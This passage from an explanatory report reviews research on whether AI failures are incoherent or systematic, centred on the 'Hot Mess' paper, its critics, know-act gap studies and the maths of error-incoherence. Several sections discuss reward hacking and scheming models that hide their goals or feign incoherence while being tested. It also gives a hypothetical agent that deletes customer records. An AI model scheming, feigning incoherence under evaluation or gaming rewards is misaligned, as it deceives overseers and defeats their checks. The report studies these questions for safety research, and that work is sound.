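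But systematic errors accumulate too. If each step also pushes the agent 0.1 units to the right, the squared bias and the variance are both 100 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 but the squared bias is 10,000, so in this example longer tasks make the error more systematic. Variance dominates in long tasks only if the steady push is very small or early random errors send runs in increasingly different directions. The second condition seems plausible for language models, since each continues from its own earlier text, but only measurements can show whether variance dominates. Hägele and colleagues present both arguments as motivation for their study and did not test either mechanism.

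### Grammatical English is just as rare

In February 2026 a LessWrong user published a critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, and had Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, write the rebuttal to the measure-zero argument. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so by the same reasoning we shouldn't expect language models to write coherent text, yet they do. Developers use a training process designed to produce useful, goal-directed behaviour rather than picking systems at random.

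In the discussion of the critique, a co-author of the paper agreed and said this was the point. Almost every interesting property is this rare, the co-author argued, so developers have to work hard for nearly all of them. A perfectly trained model would be a perfect optimiser and pursue exactly the goal it was trained on. In the co-author's view, the open question is how a very powerful but imperfect model will fall short.

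That reply is reasonable, but it means the rarity argument is little help in predicting which kind of failure is more likely. Systems that do what people intend are also vanishingly rare, so the argument shows that developers have to work to get consistent pursuit of a goal, but not that consistency is harder to train than the right goal. The critic added that AI companies are already putting great effort into systems that can solve hard problems over long periods. The author answered that this effort aims to reduce total error, not any particular kind of error, which is the same limit that applies to market competition in section 2.

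The team accepted that some of its writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and it revised the blog post. The original version said that language models are "dynamical systems, not optimizers". The team added the qualifier "natively", which leaves room for training to change them.

### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues illustrate the failures they expect with an imagined AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The meltdown was not the system's goal, and another run might have kept the plant going or failed in some other way.

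Sohl-Dickstein saw one advantage in this kind of failure. He thought an incoherent system would show its problems at every stage of development, while a supercoherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. He also suggested that people should worry more about supercoherent systems if intelligence and coherence started to increase together.

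Kraus was sceptical, partly because a very clever and coherent system could pretend to be incoherent. Rare accidents can also escape notice. If a model fails badly in one run out of 10,000, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad failures. A million runs by customers would produce about 100 such failures.

In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues advise worrying relatively more about misspecified goals and reward hacking, where a model scores well by means that defeat the purpose of the test. They would put relatively less emphasis on constraining a perfect optimiser. This advice is consistent with their expectation that variance will dominate, even though a misspecified goal is a source of bias, because their theory casts doubt only on the consistent pursuit of goals that nobody trained the model to have. On flawed rewards, they agree with the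 second version of the case for systematic failure.

The critic objected that this change in priorities depends on a claim the experiments do not support, namely that larger models remain inconsistent on hard problems. The change depends only partly on that claim, because flawed rewards would deserve attention even if larger models turned out to be very consistent. But the claim does affect how much work on other kinds of misalignment researchers can safely give up. Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that his essay was not an argument against alignment work.

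### Powerful but inconsistent

Many readers of the 2023 essay did not find the prospect of an incoherent superintelligence comforting. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied with a parody in which amoebas reason that humans are less coherent than they are, so humans surely won't pursue any goal that threatens amoebas. Yet people often kill amoebas by pouring bleach down the drain, usually without noticing. Gwern concluded that an agent much more powerful than its victims can harm them without being more coherent than they are.

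Greater power can also make the worst accidents larger, even if random errors partly cancel out. Gwern compared this to insurance. If an insurer sells a hundred times as many independent policies of the same kind, the typical deviation from its expected losses grows tenfold in money, even though it falls by a factor of ten as a percentage of those losses.

The parody is somewhat unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who never claimed that incoherent systems would be harmless. According to Kraus, he later called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible scenario. His main, narrower claim was that building very capable AI is unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal. The author who defended the 2026 paper likewise argued that people would be much better off with a powerful model that had almost no bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between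 copies and change over time. Those differences would make it harder for copies to cooperate (see section 2), but they would not prevent the meltdown.

Gwern also asked how quickly coherence would have to fall to offset a given increase in power. Neither the essay nor the survey answers this, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a system could become more effective overall while becoming less coherent. If we judge a system's power by what it achieves, our estimate already reflects what it loses through inconsistency, so lowering the estimate again for incoherence would count the same weakness twice.

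## Whether models fail to act on what they understand

The arguments so far assume that a capable model knows what it is supposed to do. If a model fails because it misread the situation, the misreading is enough to explain the failure, without a competing objective or a loose link between understanding and action. Several research teams have therefore tried to measure what a model knows separately from what it does. Unlike the cases in section 8, where models break a rule while admitting that they are breaking it, these studies used ordinary tasks in which no rule forbids the better action.

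### Working out the right move and making another

In a multi-armed bandit game, a player chooses between several buttons. Each gives a random reward that varies around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. With a limited number of presses, the player has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one found so far. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on this game, using versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

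A standard solution is the upper confidence bound algorithm, which gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the version that the largest model wrote out, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is how many of them went to this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. It is infinite for a button the player has never tried, so the algorithm tries every button early on.

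The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to write down this algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. Over 64 games of 50 presses each, the model's scores put the right button first 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases it made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

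Schmied and colleagues print an example of this. After 11 presses, the model gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. It had also miscalculated the scores for blue and green, which its own formula puts at about 1.58 and 1.75, but the untried buttons had the highest score either way.

The researchers counted a rationale as correct if its scores put the right button first, whatever the model concluded from them. In this example, the scores put the right button first, but the model wrote down the wrong conclusion and acted on it. One could therefore call this a reasoning error rather than a failure to act on what the model understood. A single example can't show how many of the other failures were like this.

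The model's weakness also seems narrower than a general inability to use what it knows. When the researchers had the model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the algorithm.

### Finding where a failure began

In a longer task, a bad result can have many causes. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation to separate them. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and has to keep the total cost as low as possible. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week, and every missed sale costs $20.

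Six things can go wrong out of the agent's sight: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how long ships wait to dock, and some of these are misleading. For example, the number of ships passing through the canal falls just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent must write a rationale with each order. A separate language model, which does not see the true state, then lists the problems that the agent describes as current in each rationale.

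To judge the orders themselves, the researchers ran two other policies on the same sequence of events. One is a simple rule that ignores all symptoms and tops up the stock to a fixed level every week. The other is a reference policy that receives the same weekly information as the agent. It updates the probability of each hidden problem by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action on a short menu. An agent's skill is then

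(cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

so 0 means that it did no better than the simple rule and 1 that it matched the reference policy.

In one sequence, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 and demand rose from week 20. Total cost was $9,101 under the simple rule, an average of $6,932 under the reference policy, and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5. The model saved $562 of a possible $2,169, which is a skill of 0.26.

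The model recognized the congestion in week 16, when it wrote that port congestion had "spiked severely". It responded by skipping that week's sea order, and orders it placed later got stuck in the backlog. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing, reasoning that 104 units were already in transit. The congestion it had diagnosed was delaying those units. Four weeks with empty shelves cost between $660 and $823 each. The reference policy, working from the same symptoms, kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared. Deb and Krishnan therefore attribute the failure to the model's actions rather than its perception.

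The same contrast appears across all 50 sequences, which each model played once:

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Sequences cheaper than simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at noticing problems, and the two with negative skill noticed them slightly sooner. A fair reference policy matters for this conclusion. *RetailBench* (2026), which has models run a simulated shop, also attributes poor results partly to models failing to act well on evidence. But according to Deb and Krishnan, its reference policy has access to facts the agent can't see, so some of the shortfall could come from missing information.

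Naming a problem is only part of understanding it. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the trapped units as four to five weeks of cover. This was a forecasting mistake, but the study classifies it as a failure of action because the model had named the congestion. The reference policy also knows the exact probabilities of problems starting and ending, while the models received only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan disclose this advantage, but part of the gap may still reflect missing knowledge. The advantage can't explain why two models did worse on average than a rule that ignores the symptoms.

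Another of their measures is harder to interpret. In the sequences with long-lasting problems, the models still ran out of stock in between 34% and 43% of the weeks when they had diagnosed the problem correctly. Yet all four ran out more often when they had diagnosed the problem than when they had missed it (34% against 19% of weeks for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to handle.

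The models erred in different directions. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule in nine sequences, and in each one it spent more on air freight than the whole difference between its result and the rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was overreacting to real problems, not to noise. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the sequences with a spike in freight prices, it never used its option to fix the price in advance. These look like standing habits, which would make the failures systematic. But each model played each sequence only once, so the study can't show whether it would repeat the same mistakes under identical conditions.

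### Asking about the knowledge separately

Researchers can also establish what a model knows by asking it a separate question. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, using more than 15,000 flawed science questions. In one, the task is to calculate the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, for a program that sorts cases into positive and negative, with equal numbers of each. The program's stated accuracy is 95%, its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right) is 90%, and its recall (the share of positive cases it finds) is 85%. These figures contradict each other, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%. GPT-4 computed the score anyway, but pointed out the contradiction when the researchers asked whether the question had a problem.

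They tested four models on 1,000 flawed questions with three prompts: a plain request for an answer, a request with a hint to mention any issue that prevents one, and a direct question about whether such an issue exists. The models recognised the flaw in these shares of cases:

| Model | Plain request | With a hint | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
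| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates what the models knew. All 1,000 questions were flawed, so a model that called every question flawed would score 100% without understanding any of them. GPT-4's explanations are some evidence that it did understand, since it named a real flaw in most of the examples the researchers print.

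They also compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model identified a flaw when asked directly but not after the plain request. After the plain request, it went straight to the arithmetic in about 35% of pairs and answered whatever part was answerable in about 25%. One question falsely stated that quenching and tempering are the same, then asked how enthalpy applies to metalworking. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and ignored the false statement. A helpful teacher might do the same, so some of these cases look more like a reasonable reading of the request than a failure to use knowledge.

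Tests of social reasoning have found a similar gap between understanding and action. Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, reported that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 seemed very good at tracking what characters in a story believed, but struggled to choose the action those beliefs called for. The models mainly had trouble finding the relevant inference when no question pointed to it. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, introduces ToMA, a benchmark that tests the link between inferring other people's beliefs and acting on them in cooperative and competitive situations. The paper concludes that good social reasoning does not guarantee good strategy, and proposes making models analyse what others think before they decide.

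*Mind Your Theory* (2024) explains why a quiz can miss this. A model has to determine whether to consider what other people think, and then infer their thoughts correctly. A question about a character's beliefs already prompts the model to consider them, so it tests only the second step.

It is also less certain here that the models have the knowledge. According to *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), most leading models performed close to chance when they had to track what other people knew and predict their actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found that GPT-4o predicted people's actions well in one setting but much less well in a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what someone would do also did not match its inferences about what that person was thinking. A correct answer about a character's beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to what the same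 model can work out in other situations.

### What models say they value

A model's description of its own values is even weaker evidence of how it will act. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly ten models and 47 people endorsed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, with how often they chose actions expressing those values. The researchers measured endorsement with a standard questionnaire and choices with ValAct-15k, their set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit. Each question offers four actions that express four different values. The correlation between endorsement and choice was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

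The researchers call this a knowledge-action gap, but the questionnaire does not test knowledge. It has the model rate how much various descriptions are "like me", and one version of the prompt included an instruction to answer as an individual reflecting on its current internal state. A model can give such ratings without them influencing its choices. Rewording the prompt also changed the ratings much more than it changed the choices.

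Even sincere values may not determine what to do in a particular case. In one of the dilemmas, a separated father plans, without consulting the mother, to take his three-year-old to a new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. Someone who values security highly could reasonably choose any of several responses.

The models' choices were consistent overall, though. Across all the dilemmas, every pair of models had almost the same profile of chosen values, with correlations of at least 0.99. Four models kept roughly the same overall profile when the researchers made their sampling more random. Random variation alone therefore does not explain the gap between the models' choices and their self-descriptions, although a stable overall profile could still hide changes on single questions.

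A second experiment comes closer to testing knowledge because it uses the same questions twice. When Huang and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that best reflected a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. When the researchers told the models to answer as a person who strongly held that value, accuracy fell, most of all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9% on average.

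The drop reached 10% on questions where the model had previously recognised the right action. Some drop was almost inevitable, because choosing questions this way sets the recognition score at 100%, so any inconsistency, even a random one, lowers the second score. If there is a gap here, it is much smaller than the one on flawed questions.

### Whether the knowledge was in use

By the definition in section 1, a model understands if it gives the right verdict when asked. But it may never have formed that verdict during the task, so it did not necessarily act against its understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* sets out three possible explanations for the gap: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the relevant facts internally but they don't affect its choice. The survey finds some support for the second, because models play better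 when a prompt has them think about the other player first. The effect of the hint on flawed questions also fits this explanation.

To test whether internal information affects a model's choice, researchers have to look inside the model, often with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference between these figures as a gap of 53 percentage points.

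That subtraction compares different things. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The other figure is the share of hazards that the model flagged, which depends on how readily it flags cases. A model could rank cases very well and still flag few hazards if its threshold for flagging is high. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the model uses it. According to the paper's title, methods for intervening on the model's internal workings could not correct its errors.

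*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) offers somewhat better evidence. Its probes read the model's internal activity while it was answering, and they often found the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, especially on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. The information was therefore present as the model answered, and not only under a different prompt. Intervening on the model as it answered also narrowed the gap between its answers and the probes'.

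*Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a more decisive experiment. Researchers would change a model's internal representation of another player's beliefs during a game such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, without asking the model about those beliefs. If the model's moves changed to match, it must have been using the representation to choose them.

Of the tests described above, the bandit game is least vulnerable to the objection about separate prompts, because the model computes the scores and chooses a button in a single response. The supply task has the same advantage for the models' diagnoses, but it doesn't show whether they knew the right order, because nobody asked them to compare orders. The test with flawed questions supports a more modest claim, that models often don't do unprompted what they can do when asked. The comparison between questionnaires and dilemmas is the weakest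 evidence, because it doesn't establish that the model knew which action was right.

### Training and stronger models

If a model has knowledge it doesn't use, training should be able to get the model to use it without teaching it anything new. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own responses to the plain request and the direct question. Each response began with a marker indicating whether the model would diagnose the question or answer it. After this training, the model recognised 67.8% of flaws under a plain request, up from 10.8%, while its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, barely changed.

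All the training responses came from Qwen itself, so it learned no new facts from a stronger model. But it may have learned to be more suspicious, because the training questions came from the same flawed collection. A version trained on GPT-4's responses reported flaws in 54% of the flawed test questions, but also in about 20% of the GPQA questions, which were sound. It still answered those GPQA questions. On the flawed questions, its stated decision differed from what it did 27.5% of the time, so this training left a small gap between decision and action.

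Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for their winnings in the bandit game. Both played better, and the share of available buttons that the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for each new button raised that share from about 50% to 70%.

The smallest model also improved at tic-tac-toe, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After training, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program. When the prompt did not list the legal moves, its average against the random opponent reached only 0.45 after training, which suggests that it had played poorly partly because it failed to identify the legal moves.

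Reinforcement learning improved the smaller models' play. The researchers say that it also narrows the gap between what a model calculates and what it chooses, but their results don't show this, because they measured that gap in the largest model and trained only the smaller ones.

Even so, these improvements make it hard to argue that training cannot bring a model's behaviour closer to its knowledge. Broersen, who argues that the disconnect between the two is permanent, accepts that models can in principle learn consistency among their beliefs, aims and actions as another pattern in text. On this view, a model could behave consistently without basing its actions on its knowledge. That would matter to someone who depends on the model's behaviour only if the consistency failed in situations unlike those in training.

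It is unclear whether the gap between spotting flaws when asked and mentioning them unasked shrinks in stronger models. The gap was 53 percentage points for GPT-4, 65 for Mixtral and 84 for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B's gap was wider than Mixtral's because it was much better at spotting flaws when asked but hardly better at mentioning them unasked.

In the bandit game, models of different sizes made different mistakes. When the researchers filled the record of past presses with repeats of one button, the smallest Gemma model pressed that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it erred by sticking to the best button it had already found.

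These are all older models, but the problem was still present in the supply task, which used models available in July 2026. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, missed more than a third of the possible savings. None of these teams has run the same test on successive generations of a model, which would be needed to establish a trend.

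## What the share of inconsistent error measures

In the supply task from section 4, each model played each sequence only once. Hägele and colleagues repeated every question many times and summarised the results in one number, error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

Since error is squared bias plus variance, the result always lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the sums can give a different result from averaging the shares for each question. Suppose a test has two questions, and the model's error is 2 on the first, all of it from bias, and 0.1 on the second, all of it from variance. The average share is 0.5, but the error-incoherence is 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. Questions with large errors dominate the result, and questions the model always gets right don't affect it.

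### One model, many runs

The textbook method measures variance by retraining a model several times, while Hägele and colleagues run one trained model repeatedly. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a company trains five models the same way, and each gives a different wrong answer to a question but repeats that answer on every run. The textbook method would find a lot of variance because the five models disagree, but each model alone has an error-incoherence of 0. Measuring a single model makes sense for judging a product, since all its users rely on copies of the same trained model.

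On the multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, the researchers drew ten random sets of worked examples for the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. A model would therefore count as inconsistent if its answer changed with the examples, even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. On the safety questions and coding tasks, they repeated the same prompt.

Hägele and colleagues checked whether 30 runs were enough by drawing 100 answers per question from OpenAI's o3-mini on the science test GPQA. The averages over the whole test settled at around 30 runs. They caution that this may not hold for individual questions, where more runs may reveal rare answers. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30.

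### Turning answers into numbers

Bias and variance require distances, and a letter such as B is not at any obvious distance from A. The *Brier score* solves this by treating an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. If A is the correct answer out of four, the ideal list is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that answers B has given (0, 1, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences, here 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging the lists from all runs gives the model's average answer, and then

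bias² = squared distance from the average answer to the ideal list

variance = average squared distance from single answers to the average answer

For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use another version, based on the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The error of a run is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the run gave to the correct option. It is 0 if the model was certain of the right answer, and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0. The average answer is a geometric mean: for each option, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities, converts the result back into a probability, and rescales so that the options add up to 1. Then

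bias² = −ln(probability of the correct option in the average answer)

variance = average KL divergence of single answers from the average answer

Suppose a model answers a two-option question many times, giving the correct option a probability of 0.8 in half of its runs and 0.2 in the other half. The geometric mean is 0.4 for each option, which becomes 0.5 when the two are rescaled to sum to 1. The error is 0.916, the sum of a squared bias of 0.693 and a variance of 0.223, so variance's share of the error is 0.24. With the Brier score, the share is 0.26.

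The two versions gave qualitatively similar results in the paper's experiments. The main text uses the Brier version only where the researchers averaged several answers into one.

Hägele and colleagues also tried scoring answers as right or wrong, but they could not calculate the share of error due to variance that way, because variance can then reduce the error. If A is correct and a model answers B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time, its usual answer is wrong, so its bias is 1. It departs from that answer 30% of the time, so its variance is 0.3. Those departures are correct, so subtracting the variance from the bias gives the error of 0.7. When the usual answer is right, variance adds to the error instead, so the two kinds of question can't be combined into one meaningful share.

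The coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. Each task comes with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, and the target is to pass them all:

error = average of (1 − result)² over all runs and tests

bias² = average of (1 − pass rate)² over all tests

variance = average of (result − pass rate)² over all runs and tests

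If an agent reaches the limit of 250 messages or one hour, its run counts as having made no changes, so the tests that needed a fix fail.

Some of the safety questions are open-ended, such as one about being disconnected. For these, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each answer into a long list of numbers, so they could measure distances between answers. They report only the variance of these lists, because bias, and therefore the share of inconsistent error, can't be calculated without a target answer. This variance can reflect harmless differences between answers as well as changes in the model's position.

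### A question with four options

The table shows the results of applying the Brier and KL formulas to six imaginary models that name one letter per run, on a question where A is correct. The figures are this report's calculations, not results from the paper. The error, bias and variance columns use the Brier score.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share (Brier) | Share (KL) |
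|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| All four equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A 70%, B, C and D 10% each | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Under the Brier score, the model that guesses completely at random has a share of only 0.50. The highest share, 0.90, belongs to a model that is usually right and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong.

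Two of the models are right 70% of the time. One always errs by answering B and has a Brier share of 0.70. The other spreads its errors evenly over all three wrong answers and has a share of 0.80. If a model is wrong in a fraction *p* of its runs, its share on this question lies between 1 − *p*, when all its wrong answers are the same, and 1 − 2*p*/3, when they are evenly spread. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the range is 0.90 to 0.93. The share therefore depends mostly on how often the model fails, and little on whether its failures resemble each other. Comparing the wrong answers only with each other would measure that resemblance directly. Two wrong answers always agree in the first model, and agree one time in three in the second.

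The KL version separates these models even less. A model that names one letter gives the others a probability of 0, which has no logarithm, so the researchers add 10⁻¹² to every probability. With that addition, any model that clearly favours the right answer has a share very close to 1.

Hägele and colleagues asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for the probability of each option, partly so that the models could express uncertainty. The answer format can greatly change the share of inconsistent error. Suppose a model is 60% sure of A, the correct answer, and 40% sure of B. If it states these probabilities in every run, its Brier error is 0.32, all of it bias, and its share is 0. If it instead names A in 60% of its runs and B in the rest, its error is 0.80 and its share is 0.60. They tried both formats and report the same overall pattern in each. The Qwen3 models, which they used to study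 the effect of size, appear to have answered with a letter rather than probabilities.

### The share on pass-or-fail tests

The dependence on the failure rate is easiest to see on a single unit test. The following derivation is also this report's own. Suppose an agent fails the test in a fraction *p* of its runs. Its average result is 1 − *p*, which lies *p* below the target of 1, so its squared bias is *p*². Every failure has a squared error of 1 and every pass has none, so the error is *p*. The variance is the remainder, *p* − *p*², and

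share = (*p* − *p*²) / *p* = 1 − *p*

On a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. If an agent deletes a customer's records in 10% of its runs, in the same way and for the same reason each time, its error-incoherence is 0.90. If it starts deleting them in 90% of its runs, its error-incoherence falls to 0.10, even though it still fails in the same way and for the same reason.

Section 1 defines a failure that occurs only in some runs as inconsistent, so 0.90 accurately describes this agent. But it does not imply that the agent's failures serve no common purpose.

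With many tests, each with its own failure rate *p*, the formula becomes

share = 1 − Σ*p*² / Σ*p*

where Σ means adding up over all tests. (SWE-bench tasks have different numbers of tests and the paper counts each task equally, so there the sums need weights.) The result has a simple interpretation. If one picks a failure at random and runs the same test again, the share is the chance that the agent passes the second time.

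An agent might fail 10% of the time on average over ten tests. If it fails each test in 10% of its runs, the share of inconsistent error is 0.90. If it always fails one test and never fails the others, the share is 0. With many tests, the share shows whether failures are concentrated on particular tests, which the average failure rate does not show.

The share of inconsistent error depends on the error rate, although Hägele and colleagues write in the revised blog post about their paper that measuring the relative contribution of variance "disentangles error type and error rate". On a single test, the error rate completely determines the share. Over many tests, the two are partly separated, because the same average rate can go with very different shares, but the rate still limits how high the share can be. An agent that fails half the time on average can't have a share above 0.50.

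Two runs may also fail the same unit test because of different bugs, and the formula counts these as the same result. So a low share on coding tasks shows that an agent keeps failing the same tests, though it may be making different mistakes each time.

### Whether harder tasks must have a higher share

One of the paper's main findings is that the share rises with the length of a model's reasoning, and models tend to reason longer on harder questions. A LessWrong commenter, Imran, called this trivially obvious. Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect them to become more coherently misaligned at the same time, so the share of error that comes from mistakes has to grow. Another commenter agreed that the finding was not very surprising, but thought it might be surprising if the share also rose with model size.

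The formula for pass-or-fail tests does not support Imran's argument. If a harder set of tests raises every failure rate from 10% to 30%, the share falls from 0.90 to 0.70. More generally, doubling every failure rate doubles Σ*p*²/Σ*p* and so lowers the share.

The share can rise with difficulty only if failures also become less concentrated on particular tests. For example, an agent might always fail one of ten easy tests and always pass the other nine, which gives a share of 0, but fail each of ten hard tests half the time, which gives a share of 0.50. On multiple-choice questions, the Brier share can also rise somewhat if wrong answers become more varied.

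A repeated mistake counts as bias (section 1), so Imran's argument is wrong to treat all mistakes as variance and all bias as misalignment. A model that lacks some piece of chemistry may choose the same wrong option in every run, and there are more chances for this on hard questions. A rise in the share on harder tasks is therefore an empirical finding about models, at least on tests scored in these ways. The calculation does not cover the KL version when models state probabilities, and it does not show whether difficulty or length causes the rise (section 7).

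### What the share implies about goals

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* separates two complaints: that the paper's definition may not capture what people mean by coherence, and that the experiments may not support the conclusions even if the definition does. It concentrates on the experiments and leaves the definition to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM.

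RobertM describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error is tiny, but variance makes up all but about a billionth of it, so the model counts as extremely incoherent. RobertM does not see why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals against human interests. A co-author of the paper replied, as mentioned in section 3, that any unintended goal of such a model would differ between copies and over time.

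The reply works if a model's errors fall on both sides of the target and cancel out, which can happen when the answer is a number. Errors can't cancel on a pass-or-fail test, because no run can do better than pass. On such a test, a variance of 0.001 means a failure rate of about 0.1% and a bias of about 0.001, which is a thousand times RobertM's figure. The share of inconsistent error is still 0.999. In a million runs, this model would fail about 1,000 times, and every failure could be the same action with the same aim. The low failure rate is good news, but the high share adds no evidence that the copies would be pursuing conflicting aims.

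RobertM also points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent, and so does a rock. The co-author accepted this for the broken model, but said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare the rock's behavior with that objective. David Johnston (see section 2) thought the objection missed the point because the paper is about highly capable systems. That answer is fair for the far future but less satisfying for comparisons between small and large models, where a small model may have a low share of inconsistent error simply because it lacks knowledge and so repeats the same errors.

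RobertM complained that the paper confuses a lack of ability with a harmful tendency. In one experiment, small networks learn to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks with the most bias are bad at this, and RobertM saw no sense in which they are misaligned. The co-author was unsure what RobertM meant by "propensity", since a lack of ability can also cause a model to behave in a particular way. The co-author also expected measured trends in bias and variance to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

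RobertM has the stronger argument about goals. Knowing that a model always fails in the same way helps predict its behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done otherwise. Finding that out requires a separate test of ability, such as asking the model which action is right (section 4), and the share of inconsistent error doesn't include one.

Another reader objected that an ideal player would count as heavily incoherent in games that reward random play, such as rock-paper-scissors (section 2). It would if researchers compared each move with one supposedly correct move, but if they compared its long-run winnings with the best achievable, there would be no error to divide up. The objection matters little for the paper's multiple-choice questions, which have one correct answer each, but it would matter for negotiation or security. The same reader wanted variety from a language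 model in creative writing, which also has no single correct answer.

### Goals that stay hidden during testing

RobertM's most serious objection is that the paper basically assumes away scheming, in which a model hides a goal of its own while appearing to follow the intended one. In the comments, RobertM adds that a schemer could look friendly but "incoherent" for as long as researchers are measuring it.

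The co-author answered that a schemer fits the framework well because it consistently brings about a particular outcome that people do not want, which is bias. Johnston agreed that there are reasons to expect low variance from schemers, but not from models that merely make mistakes. But RobertM was talking about what researchers would see before a schemer acts, while the co-author described what the schemer would eventually do. If a schemer behaves well in every test, its measured error comes only from ordinary mistakes, not from its hidden goal, and those mistakes may well be inconsistent.

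Even a test that caught the schemer might not change the share much. Suppose a model takes 1,000 pass-or-fail tests and fails each in 2% of its runs, for a share of 0.98. Researchers then add one test in which it always betrays its users. The share drops only to about 0.93, because the betrayal is only one of 1,001 tests and the formula gives it no more weight than a formatting error. Someone looking for a single dangerous habit should therefore examine the bias on each test. The betrayal would stand out with a bias of 1, compared with 0.02 on every other test.

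Johnston called the paper's evidence "extremely weak" support for expecting very capable AI to be more prone to confusion than to scheming, but he welcomed it as a way to study the question at all. His assessment seems about right for the share on its own, because many different patterns of failure can produce the same value.

### Depending on the right target

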